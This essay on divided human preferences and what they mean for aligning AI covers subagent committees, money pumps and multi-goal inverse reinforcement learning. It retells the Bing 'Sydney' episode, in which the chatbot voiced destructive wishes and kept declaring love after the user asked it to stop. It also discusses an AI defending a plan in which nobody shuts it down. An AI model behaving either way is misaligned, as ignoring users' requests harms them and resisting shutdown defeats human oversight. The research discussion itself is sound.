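Kulveit gives cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an example of an approach that asks questions. In it, an AI is uncertain about a person's goals and learns them by interacting with her. At nine o'clock, Mara's assistant could ask whether she will be proud of herself tomorrow, whether her friends are missing her, or how tired she is. She could answer all three honestly, and each answer would favour a different evening. If the assistant asked only one, its choice of question would partly determine the result.

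An AI can have the same effect without asking questions, by provoking a reaction. If it shows Mara photos of her friends and then measures what she approves of, it has favored her wish for company. Asking her how she wants the AI to interpret her may not settle the matter either, because she could have several stable answers.

One commenter on the essay thought that aligning an AI with a collection of agents would be "not too hard" given a reasonable way to divide utility fairly between them. Much of the difficulty is in choosing that method, since bargaining theory offers several. The commenter also assumed that the AI can find out what the parts want, but its choice of questions can distort what it finds.

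### The Sydney conversation

In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in its Bing search engine. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked to it for two hours and described the conversation in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of herself that a person hides and represses. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free and alive, and listed destructive things it might do. Later it declared its love for Roose and insisted that he didn't love his wife.

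Kulveit and Hadshar think that whether Sydney was misaligned depends on what it was supposed to be aligned with, though people usually consider this a clear case of misalignment. Roose presumably wanted to stay with his wife. They suggest that he also wanted a great story, and he got one without leaving her. In their simplified account, Microsoft told the chatbot to be helpful, engaging and inoffensive, and those aims can conflict. Part of Microsoft may also have wanted attention while another part feared bad publicity. They argue that everything Sydney did can be described as aligned under some unstated way of handling these conflicts, but they don't conclude that it was aligned.

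The transcript supports the great-story reading for only part of the conversation. Early on, Roose urged the chatbot to be as unfiltered as possible, and kept pressing when it produced messages asking him to stop. After it declared its love, he tried several times to change the subject, said he was getting uncomfortable and told it he was happily married. It kept returning to love, so it failed to do what he was asking. But he may have been divided, because he also writes that he could have closed the window but stayed to see whether it could go back to being a search assistant.

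Crediting Sydney with the famous article also relies on hindsight. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes the opposite mistake. If in 2000 an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, someone judging by consequences could call that AI misaligned because Transformers later did serious harm. The paper recommends treating alignment as relative to a target that someone has specified and that is testable in principle. If Microsoft had specified that a user's latest request to change the subject takes priority, the transcript would show that Sydney failed.

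Little evidence suggests that the chatbot was trying to produce a good article. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023), Sean McGregor compares the chatbot to an improviser who accepts a partner's premise and builds on it. The chatbot's hidden instructions called for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging" but not controversial. McGregor argues that these instructions, the earlier messages and the statistics of online speech can explain every reply. Kulveit told Filan only that a really smart model might have guessed from Roose's tone that he wanted a juicy interview.

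A commenter, Mazianni, argued that the chatbot Sydney was "exactly aligned" and that Roose was self-unaligned, because Roose had brought up repressed feelings and Sydney then applied the idea to his marriage. But Roose had asked about Sydney's shadow self and put off discussing his own.

Microsoft's reaction was mixed too. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that this was "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having". The company also explained that long chats confused the model, and it limited users to five inputs per session, as *Bing Unbound* reports. The limit is better evidence of what Microsoft wanted on reflection than the conversation is.

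### Would following instructions be enough?

A commenter on Kulveit and Hadshar's post, avturchin, proposed that people tell an AI to do what they say and to do no damage, instead of having it guess human values, because death and injury are easier to describe than a good future. In 2018, Kulveit had similarly expected a person's parts to agree easily that it is better not to die a horrible death. Another commenter, Matthew Opitz, replied that people will disagree even about what counts as death, for instance if someone uploads their mind to a computer.

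Kulveit answered that doing what a person says is roughly the same as aiming at the output of Σ, and raised three problems. Understanding most requests takes a fairly complex model of what the speaker means. Instructions also conflict, and since almost any action risks some damage, a strict ban on damage could mean doing nothing. Finally, a strong learner will still learn what led the person to say the words.

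The last of these is the weakest, because an assistant can know why Mara said "stop" and still act only on the instruction, as good secretaries do all the time. The more serious difficulty is that Mara said two things, so someone has to decide whether to follow what she said at noon or at nine o'clock. OpenAI's default of following the latest instruction settles this, and Mara can plan around it if she knows about it, but it favours whichever wish is strongest when she last speaks.

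### Can the problem wait?

Kulveit and Hadshar complain that alignment researchers play a "shell game" with self-unalignment, or conflict within a person, by assuming that an aligned AI will know how to handle it. They object that existing systems have to deal with divided people, and that much more powerful systems will probably develop through a series of less powerful ones. Kulveit told Filan that the problem can't wait even until there are AI research assistants of roughly human ability, because those assistants would probably find some of a person's preferences easier to represent than others.

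Leaving the problem to an AI can also be circular. One proposal is to have people deliberate for thousands of years in a protected setting. Kulveit and Hadshar like the idea, but they think an AI that could reliably arrange this would already need to be well aligned. Charlie Steiner commented that people can accept several possible outcomes as long as the reasoning process is trustworthy by their own standards. Kulveit replied that we partly understand human deliberation, but did not trust a series of ever stronger language models to deliberate about how to train the next one.

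These arguments show that every assistant needs some rule for divided users, but not that a complete theory has to come first. An assistant that can only book hotels and mute a phone can use a crude rule, as long as people can undo its mistakes. The case against waiting for a better system is much stronger when an AI affects what Mara comes to want, because by the time that system arrives, she may no longer have the wishes it should have taken into account.

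Another commenter, baturinsky, argued that thinking and arguing about values is itself something people value. On this view, an AI should leave decisions about values to people when it can, even if it would make them well.

### Attempts at a theory

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, which might do for this subject what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. Social choice theory can turn votes into a decision, but not into an agent. Kulveit wants to describe the whole and its parts as the same type of object, so that we can define what it would mean for a person to be kind to her parts, or for one part to become a dictator. A commenter objected that several agents are a very poor model of a single human mind. The evidence on human valuation supports that objection, although the theory could still apply to companies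 and states.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes measuring how much a person's layers of preference disagree in a given situation, and having AI systems avoid increasing that disagreement. In its example, someone works to support their family, but the job is so draining that it harms the family. The remedy is to revise the work goal so that it serves the family again. But if an AI system relied on this measure alone, making the person stop caring about the family would also count as an improvement, because it would reduce the disagreement.

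Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study when combining agents into a larger one can benefit every member. They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to that outcome. The combined agent's distribution is proportional to the product of the members' distributions, each raised to the power of its weight. They prove that combining agents this way can't make every member strictly better off when there are only two outcomes, but sometimes can when there are three or more.

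Suppose that one evening, when she is very tired, ambition and companionship both give bed a probability of 90%. Ambition gives the book 8% and dinner 2%, while companionship gives the book 2% and dinner 8%. Combining them with equal weights gives bed about 92% and the other two about 4% each. Each part's expected utility rises from about −0.375 under its own distribution to −0.360 under the combined one, because the combination makes bed, which they both favour, more likely.

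In Mara's original three-way conflict, by contrast, if each part gives the same three probabilities to its first, second and last choices, combining their distributions with equal weights gives each of the three possible evenings a probability of one-third. Unless the parts were already indifferent, each does worse under the combination than under its own distribution.

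## When do incomplete preferences amount to a committee of parts?

A person torn between two options may refuse to swap either for the other. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a diner who prefers both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. She won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

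Her preferences are incomplete because she neither ranks these two pizzas nor regards them as equally good. If she were indifferent, she would trade back and forth as long as trading was free. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes indifference from incompleteness by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh, but someone torn between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be torn if the egg comes with a dollar.

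The same test shows why a single utility function can't describe some people. Suppose the diner prefers extra pepperoni to ordinary pepperoni, but won't trade mushroom for either of them, or either of them for mushroom. Mushroom would need the same number as each pepperoni pizza, because she would trade up if the numbers differed. That is impossible, because she prefers extra pepperoni to ordinary, so those two need different numbers. If the only choices were ordinary pepperoni and mushroom, we could give them equal numbers and explain her refusals as a slight reluctance to change.

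### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth describes the diner as a committee whose two members must both agree to any change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, each regardless of the other topping. Neither objects to adding a topping to a plain pizza, but the first vetoes switching from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second vetoes the reverse.

A similar committee can represent anyone who chooses deterministically among a finite number of options and whose preferences never run in a circle. Each member has a utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if some member gains and none loses. One way to build the committee is to appoint a member for every complete ranking that agrees with the preferences the person does have. All the members then share any preference she has. Where she has no preference between two options, some members rank the first higher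 and others the second, so they block a trade in either direction. The diner needs two members, one who puts pepperoni above mushroom and one who puts it below. With infinitely many options, the committee may have to be infinite. Wentworth left choice under uncertainty as an open problem.

The result extends to path-dependent preferences, which depend on how someone reached her present situation. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if she came from Washington, but Boston to New York if she came from Philadelphia. The contradiction disappears if we count "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different situations. The traveller can't move from one to the other, so she has no preference between them, and a committee can represent the missing preference. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Prices may be the same on two days, but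 if wealth has passed from some traders to others in between, the market as a whole will hold different investments.

### Money pumps

A common argument for having a single utility function is that other people can exploit anyone who lacks one. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The professor starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. A money pump is a series of offers like this, which leaves someone paying for what she could have kept for free.

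Majority voting would expose Mara to the same treatment, because her parts would vote for the book over bed, bed over dinner, and dinner over the book. Looking ahead wouldn't protect her. Suppose she will write unless she accepts one of three offers, which she knows will come in turn. The first lets her pay a dollar to commit to writing, the second is bed, and the third is dinner. Once she accepts an offer, her choice is final. At the third offer, she would choose dinner over the book. Foreseeing that, she would choose bed at the second. She therefore pays the dollar at the first, as long as the majority would still prefer the book to bed after paying it. Gustafsson uses a sequence of this form against people who plan ahead.

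A committee with vetoes can't return to an option it has left, because every change it accepts benefits some member and harms none. But if Mara's parts had vetoes, she would spend every evening on whatever she was already doing.

### What the members could gain from a contract

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell retracted the claim that incomplete preferences are harmless. Nate Soares had persuaded Wentworth that the committee passes up gains that all its members could share. In their example, John and David share a pizza. David values mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy at 1, 2 and 3, and John values them at 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

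Suppose they start with mushroom on 25 of 100 evenings and anchovy on the other 75. The only offer is anchovy when they have mushroom, and pepperoni when they have anchovy. The table gives the expected number of evenings they eat each pizza and what an average evening is worth to each of them.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25 | 75 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
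| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 25 | 75 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| John gives up his, and David has a one-in-three chance of losing his | 0 | 75 | 25 | 2.75 | 1.50 |

David would refuse to give up his veto outright, because he would lose too many anchovy evenings. The lottery solves this by keeping the expected number of anchovy evenings at 75. They draw once, when they sign the contract. The only overall effect is to replace 25 evenings of mushroom with 25 of pepperoni, which both prefer.

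After the draw, one utility function describes the pair's preferences. If David has lost his veto, they rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. If he has kept it, they still can't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but they now prefer both to mushroom, so the function can give anchovy and pepperoni the same utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that contracts like this can benefit a committee whenever it prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either.

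They admit that the argument is informal. The members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they have to agree about which offers are likely. The gain also depends on which trades are offered, since John would have no reason to sign if nobody ever offered pepperoni for anchovy.

A person's parts also have no court to enforce their contracts. Mara's ambition might allow a dinner on Tuesday in return for writing on Wednesday, but by Wednesday her desire for company has already received its side of the deal. Ainslie's account of willpower offers one possible form of enforcement, since breaking the deal would lead Mara to expect to break later ones.

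### Planning ahead without filling the gaps

Thornley and Sami Petersen think a person can collect such gains and still have incomplete preferences. Suppose someone with the pair's preferences has a mushroom pizza and knows she can trade it for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. She can compare the final results of her plans and reject any that is worse than another she could reach. That rules out keeping the mushroom, because she prefers pepperoni to mushroom. She can then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and she still doesn't rank those two.

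In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proves that an agent following a rule of this kind never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it doesn't know what will happen. Petersen attributes the committee's losses to considering only the next trade and keeping what it has unless it prefers the offer. An agent can have incomplete preferences without doing either.

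Gustafsson argues that rational preferences must be complete, using money pumps that assume a rational person ignores options she can no longer reach. Much of the disagreement is over that assumption. Suppose a woman trades the egg and a dollar for the album, and someone then offers her the egg alone in exchange. If she compares only the egg and the album, she may accept and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. People remember what they have given up, and Thornley shows that this policy need never require them to act against a preference, so it is a reasonable way to handle a gap.

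Petersen proves that a long series of choices doesn't gradually fill the gaps in a person's preferences if she has foreseen every option she encounters. If she hasn't, some gaps may close, but others always remain. Wentworth objected in the comments that once an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's essay compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. When it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it prefers hay, and tomorrow it might go to the water.

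Wentworth and Petersen were also arguing about AI. Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they wouldn't use resources to cause or prevent their own shutdown. Wentworth feared that once a system had settled on a plan in which nobody shuts it down, it would defend that plan. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements to prevent this.

### When a group of agents counts as one

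The members of Wentworth's committee have goals, but when the group's preferences are incomplete, it is unclear whether the group has goals too. Kulveit's proposed theory of hierarchical agency is meant to describe the members and the group in the same terms. For now, Kulveit counts a group as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict what it does, a test based on Dennett's work. A company would often pass, and a crowd in a shopping mall probably wouldn't.

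Kulveit wants the theory to cover conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at its parts' expense. Some people, for example, seem to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives. Kulveit doesn't know of any existing mathematics that does all this, and the essay doesn't supply a formal theory of its own. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames suit actions better than beliefs or goals. Active inference, which extends predictive processing to action, looks more promising because it represents nearly everything as a belief.

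A commenter on the essay sketched a formal model in which a choice counts as intentional if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the one best choice. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both choose to flip. Each flip can be intentional, because each player may expect the other to predict a fixed choice, but the pair of flips can't be intentional as a single choice, because a random mixture of results is never better than the best result in the mixture. The commenter added that a good theory of when many agents count as one might let us keep treating people as single agents.

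Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) makes stronger assumptions about the parts. It treats goals as subagents that understand their situation well enough to protect themselves. They bargain with one another and with a further goal of making the whole set more systematic. A simple goal can keep its influence if it secured a deal early, as Ngo thinks some childhood goals did. He suggests such deals might hold because someone who breaks her past self's commitments can't expect her future self to keep hers. He calls all this speculative and vague.

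In 2025 Ngo developed the idea into a proposal for a "scale-free" theory, which would apply equally to a person's parts, a person and a country. Ngo thinks that adding up the members' utilities is too crude. If Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, a weighted sum either favors giving it all to one of them or rates every division equally. Ngo would have them bargain over a procedure that both have reason to follow, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. A larger coalition might use prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions to choose actions, and a random ballot to settle values. The random ballot avoids Arrow's theorem on the limits of voting. Ngo conjectures that bargaining would often lead to something like this, but hasn't proved it.

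Ngo, Lee and Kondor show that an agent can gain by joining a group while one of its own parts loses, but their proofs apply only to their own probabilistic model. For example, Mara might benefit from joining a writers' group even if the group's habits left her desire for rest worse off.

### What the committee result implies about people

Wentworth suggested that human behaviour is roughly what a committee of utility maximizers would choose. Wentworth would bet that an AI able to read a person's preferences from a complete map of the connections in her brain would find several optimizers negotiating rather than one. The committee result gives little support to that bet, because we built the members by writing out rankings that fit the person's choices. Anyone with a gap in her preferences therefore gets at least two members, whatever caused the gap. Lee and colleagues likewise say that the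 components in their model needn't match any circuit or persona inside a trained network.

A single set of tastes could produce the diner's choices. Suppose she values ordinary pepperoni and mushroom at 5 points each and extra pepperoni at 5.5, and loses 1 point whenever she switches from one topping to another. She will trade ordinary pepperoni for extra, but she won't trade between mushroom and either kind of pepperoni. We could test this explanation by letting her order when she has no pizza yet. She will always choose extra pepperoni over mushroom if she merely dislikes switching, but she may choose mushroom if she is torn between the two.

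Unanimity also describes many inner conflicts poorly. One reader of *Why Subagents?* thought unanimity suited a unified mind better than a person whose parts fight for control. Another replied that only the parts strong enough to block a decision need to agree. But if Mara's ambition had been strong enough to block her decision to stop at nine o'clock, she would have kept writing.

Wentworth's method could still accommodate her reversal by assigning different hidden states to Mara at noon and Mara at nine. But if we add a new state whenever she surprises us, no state recurs, and even the professor who paid the dean $60 has consistent preferences. Gustafsson similarly points out that describing outcomes too finely would make any sequence of choices compatible with rationality. To make the committee a testable claim about Mara, someone would have to specify the hidden states in advance, such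 as how tired she is, and use them to predict when she will change her plans.

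## Can behaviour reveal which parts a person has?

A restaurant customer orders chicken when the menu lists only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described this diner in 1957. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) use her in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* to ask how many rankings are needed to explain a person's choices.

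A single ranking can't explain her choices. If she ranks steak above chicken, she should order steak from the short menu too, and if she ranks chicken above steak, she shouldn't order steak from the long one. Her choices break a rule economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that someone who picks an option from a long menu should also pick it from any shorter menu that still includes it. A single ranking can explain a person's choices if and only if those choices obey this rule.

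We could explain the diner as two selves, one who prefers chicken and one who prefers steak and takes over when frog's legs are on the menu. The economist Amartya Sen's explanation needs only one self, who learns from the menu. She prefers a good steak to chicken and chicken to a bad steak, and she takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen.

An AI ordering for her should act differently under the two explanations. Suppose the menu lists only steak and chicken, but the AI knows from reviews that the kitchen is excellent. If she is one self who uses the menu to judge the kitchen, the AI should order steak, even though she has always ordered chicken from menus like this. If she is two selves, the reviews don't help it choose. It could order chicken because the self who prefers chicken is usually in control when the menu is short, or it could ask whether that self ought to be in control.

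### How many rankings does it take?

Kalai and colleagues say that a set of rankings explains a person's choices if, on every menu, at least one ranking puts the chosen option above the others. With *N* options, *N* rankings are enough, because each option can come first in one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that *N* − 1 are always enough.

To prove this, take any option *b* that the person doesn't choose when everything is available. For each other option, write a ranking that puts that option first and *b* second. If she picks something other than *b* from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains her choice. If she picks *b*, the menu must lack at least one option, because she doesn't pick *b* from the full menu. A ranking that puts a missing option first then explains her choice, because *b* is the highest-ranked option on the menu.

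The diner doesn't choose chicken from the full menu, so *b* can be chicken. One ranking is then steak, chicken, frog's legs, and the other is frog's legs, chicken, steak. The second explains why she orders chicken from the short menu, but it also implies a self whose favourite food is frog's legs, which she may never have ordered. If *b* is frog's legs instead, one ranking is steak, frog's legs, chicken, and the other is chicken, frog's legs, steak. Her choices fit both pairs, so they don't determine what her selves want, even if we assume she has as few selves as possible.

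As the number of options, *N*, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than *N* − 1 rankings can explain falls towards zero. With 20 options, the bound in the proof implies that 18 or fewer rankings can explain fewer than one pattern in 500. People don't choose at random, so this isn't an estimate of how many selves they have. But 19 rankings can explain any pattern of choices among 20 options, and Kalai and colleagues consider an explanation less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

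Some simple habits take several rankings to explain. Suppose someone always orders the second-cheapest wine because she thinks the cheapest is undrinkable. Explaining her choices from a list of *N* wines takes log₂ *N* rankings, rounded up, so a list of 64 gives her six rankings, or six selves. With four wines, from A (the cheapest) to D, the two rankings are B, A, D, C and C, D, A, B. One of them picks the wine she orders from any menu, but neither resembles her reasoning. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale would need more than 40 rankings for 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the voter might be better explained as balancing two opposed motives in every choice. Their method can't produce that explanation because it assumes that a single ranking determines each choice.

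A person can also be divided in ways that don't show in her behaviour. For example, someone might do the most moral thing available if it is moral enough, and otherwise do whatever benefits her most. She has two motives, but a single ranking of options can explain all her choices. If she instead gave up on morality whenever it required too great a sacrifice, explaining her choices would typically take two rankings.

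Even finding the smallest set of rankings that explains a person's choices can be impractical. Apesteguia and Ballester prove in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that the problem is NP-complete when the observer has seen choices from an arbitrary collection of menus, so probably no efficient method solves every case. The problem seems easier if the observer has seen a choice from every menu, but 20 options make more than a million menus.

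### Does it help to know how the parts combine?

The problem in the voter's case typically remains even if we stop assuming that one part decides alone and know exactly how the parts' preferences combine into a decision. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that such a theory usually has no testable implications unless it also limits the number of selves, because one can add another self whenever a prediction fails.

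They also measure a person's irrationality by how often her choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and show that the range of behaviour an aggregation rule is sure to explain grows in proportion to the number of selves. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), shows that one class of rules needs, in general, at most five "reasons" (selves) for every "mistake" (violation).

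A model with a small, fixed number of selves is more informative because a person's choices could show it to be wrong. In Borah and Garg's *Self Control and Behavioral Choices* (2021), a person has a "should-self" and a "want-self". She first rules out the options her should-self ranks lowest, which would make her feel guilty, and then picks what her want-self likes best among the rest. Suppose Mara's should-self ranks the book first, bed second and dinner last, while her want-self ranks them in the opposite order. If she rules out only dinner, she goes to bed, which is neither self's first choice. Borah and Garg work out which patterns of choice fit the model and how far those choices identify each self's preferences. But this identifies Mara's selves only if she has exactly two, and one rules out options before the other chooses.

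### Telling goals from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning faces a similar difficulty even when a person has only one set of goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes her biases. Even if an AI knew exactly what she would do in every situation, it couldn't infer her goals, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce her actual behaviour.

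Here are some pairs that would all produce Mara's evenings:

| What Mara wants | How she turns it into behaviour |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | She behaves this way whatever her goals are |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To finish her book, see her friends and rest | She plans fairly well but gives in to temptation |
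| The exact opposite of that | She plans in a way that reliably defeats her goals |

Occam's razor, the usual preference for the simplest explanation, doesn't rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. The planner and reward function together determine the person's behaviour, so that program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that describes the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations in the first three rows come close to that limit, because a few extra lines of code can build each of them from the behaviour. The explanation in the last row is about as simple as the sensible one above it, since it only puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward.

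They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to describe human bias in great detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. The theorem also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short, but they would already have to know which explanation was true.

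This uncertainty could lead an AI to serve a person badly. If the AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

### What parts add to the problem

If a person has several parts, an observer also has to work out how many there are, what each one wants and how they combine. Suppose the parts' rewards add up, and an evening of writing is worth 10 points to Mara in total. All 10 might come from ambition, or 7 might come from ambition and 3 from companionship, because her friends are waiting to read the book. Her behaviour depends only on the total, so an observer can't tell from it which case is true.

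An assistant that maximizes the parts' total doesn't need to know which parts make it up. An assistant that must protect each part from being ignored, or give each an equal say, does need to know. With equal say, even the number of parts affects the result. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal adds to the problem if each part has its own planner, because an observer can apply it to any of them separately. A sensible account with three parts then has seven rivals in which at least one part wants the opposite of what it seems to want.

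### When the model of the person is wrong

In practice, researchers get round these problems by assuming a particular link between goals and behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred goals can be badly wrong too. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies people who discount the future hyperbolically. In its example, buying a gym membership is worth −1 point, exercising is worth −16 and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. The person divides each amount by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. At the start, buying the membership and using it is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys it. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

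An assistant that assumed exponential discounting, which rules out such reversals, would misread this behaviour. If she bought the membership and then went home, it would have to conclude that she didn't mind paying for it. If she kept doing this, it might renew the membership for her.

Using the right discount curve doesn't fully solve the problem. If she had foreseen her change of mind, she would have gone home without paying, and if she could have committed herself in advance, she would have exercised. It is unclear which of these choices an assistant should treat as the best way to pursue her goals. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents who don't discount exponentially, behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy.

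*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. It works out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. It also cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate one reduces them. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

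Inverse reinforcement learning can still work well when the goals are narrow and the assumptions are roughly right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project improved route quality by 16–24%. But someone choosing a route has usually already decided where to go, and Mara's difficulty lies in that earlier kind of decision.

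### Recovering goals that switch

Other researchers have dropped the assumption that one reward function explains all the behaviour. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, give the example of a driver who tries to reach the shops safely one day and rushes to a meeting the next. Their method starts with random guesses about the goals. It then estimates how likely each trip is to have come from each goal, refits the goals using those estimates, and repeats the two steps.

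Suppose an assistant guesses that Mara spends half her evenings pursuing the book and half pursuing company. One evening, it sees her open the laptop and turn off her phone. If it thinks she would do this 60% of the time when pursuing the book and 10% of the time when pursuing company, there is a 6 in 7 chance that she is pursuing the book this evening. When the assistant refits the two goals, it will count this evening mostly towards the book.

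Babeş-Vroman and colleagues separated simulated travellers with different goals and also applied their method to a human driver in a simple highway simulator. They assumed that each trip has a single goal, that people pursue their goals nearly optimally, and that a goal is a weighted sum of features the researchers have listed. The researchers also choose the maximum number of goals. To decide how to act, the system averages the possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is. The averaging is meant to handle uncertainty about which goal Mara has tonight, but the same formula could describe a compromise between goals she has all at once.

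Researchers have tried to avoid fixing the number of goals in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a statistical model that can add goals as needed to fit the data, though such methods are hard to scale. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group similar behaviour before inferring a reward for each group. Their method beat an earlier one at both grouping behaviour and inferring rewards, without needing to know the number of groups. But similar behaviour can have different motives. If Mara writes on Monday because she loves the book and on Tuesday because she is avoiding a friend, the method will probably group the two evenings together.

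The groups may also be different people rather than parts of one person. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a study that used a similar method to sort students into types by how they behaved while learning, with a different goal for each type. The mathematics would be the same if all the data came from one student on different days.

The most relevant method for inner conflict lets the goal change during an activity. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) assumes that at each step an agent pursues one of a fixed number of goals, with some noise. A small neural network uses the history so far to estimate how likely each goal is. The method then combines that estimate with how well each goal would explain the next action.

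They tested it on ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours exploring a dark maze with 127 locations. The mice could get water at one spot, at most once every 90 seconds. When set to find three goals, the method found reaching the water, returning to the entrance and what looked like exploration. On data not used to fit it, its log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for the best earlier method. This means it gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52%, up from 48%.

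This is good evidence that the mice's goals changed over time, because a model with one goal reached only about 42%. It is weaker evidence that they had three goals. The fit kept improving up to six goals, the most that Sheng and colleagues tried, although the gains got smaller. The researchers chose three partly because there were two obvious things to do in the maze, and partly to compare their results with earlier work.

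Sheng and colleagues also tested the method on robot arms that people had steered by remote control to pick up and move objects. It divided the movements into approaching or leaving, grasping, carrying and idling. The fit again kept improving with more goals, but they used four because the further ones were too brief to name. Someone who reaches for a cup, grasps it and carries it to a shelf is following one plan and doesn't have separate selves for grasping and carrying. So when this method finds several goals, they may be stages of one activity rather than parts that disagree.

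A model that fits behaviour better also isn't guaranteed to identify goals more accurately. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true goals, an agent headed for a target but became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. The switching model predicted the agent's behaviour best. It also estimated the agent's goal after it gave up more accurately than a single-goal method did, with an average error of 5.60 against 6.74. But the single-goal method estimated the agent's earlier goal more accurately, with an error of 2.06 against 2.40.

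### What could narrow the choice?

Behaviour is more useful for comparing two specific explanations than for finding one from scratch. Boltzmann rationality explains Mara's thirty evenings as one set of preferences plus noise. Alternatively, her three parts may take turns, with ambition in control 40% of the time, companionship 40% and rest 20%, which matches how often she wrote, saw friends and went to bed early. Suppose her friends go away for a month. Under Boltzmann rationality, the ratio of writing to sleep stays at two to one, so she should write on about 67% of evenings. If her parts take turns, companionship will choose the book with dinner impossible, so she should write on 80%.

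If she did write on 80% of those evenings, that would count against Boltzmann rationality. It wouldn't show that she has three parts, because a single person whose tastes varied with her mood could do the same. A similar test for the diner would be to tell her that the kitchen is excellent and then show her a menu without frog's legs. If she orders steak, she had probably been using the menu to judge the kitchen.

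Brain data can suggest explanations that need neither several selves nor learning. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) study a model in which the brain scales down the options' values by an amount that depends on the whole menu. This makes the values smaller relative to the noise in the decision, so mistakes become more common. Suppose the diner values chicken at 6 and steak at 5. Under Boltzmann rationality with *β* equal to 1, she picks chicken over steak about 73% of the time. If adding frog's legs to the menu causes her brain to halve the values, that falls to about 62%. This could explain a diner who orders steak somewhat more often from the long menu, but not one who always orders it from that menu.

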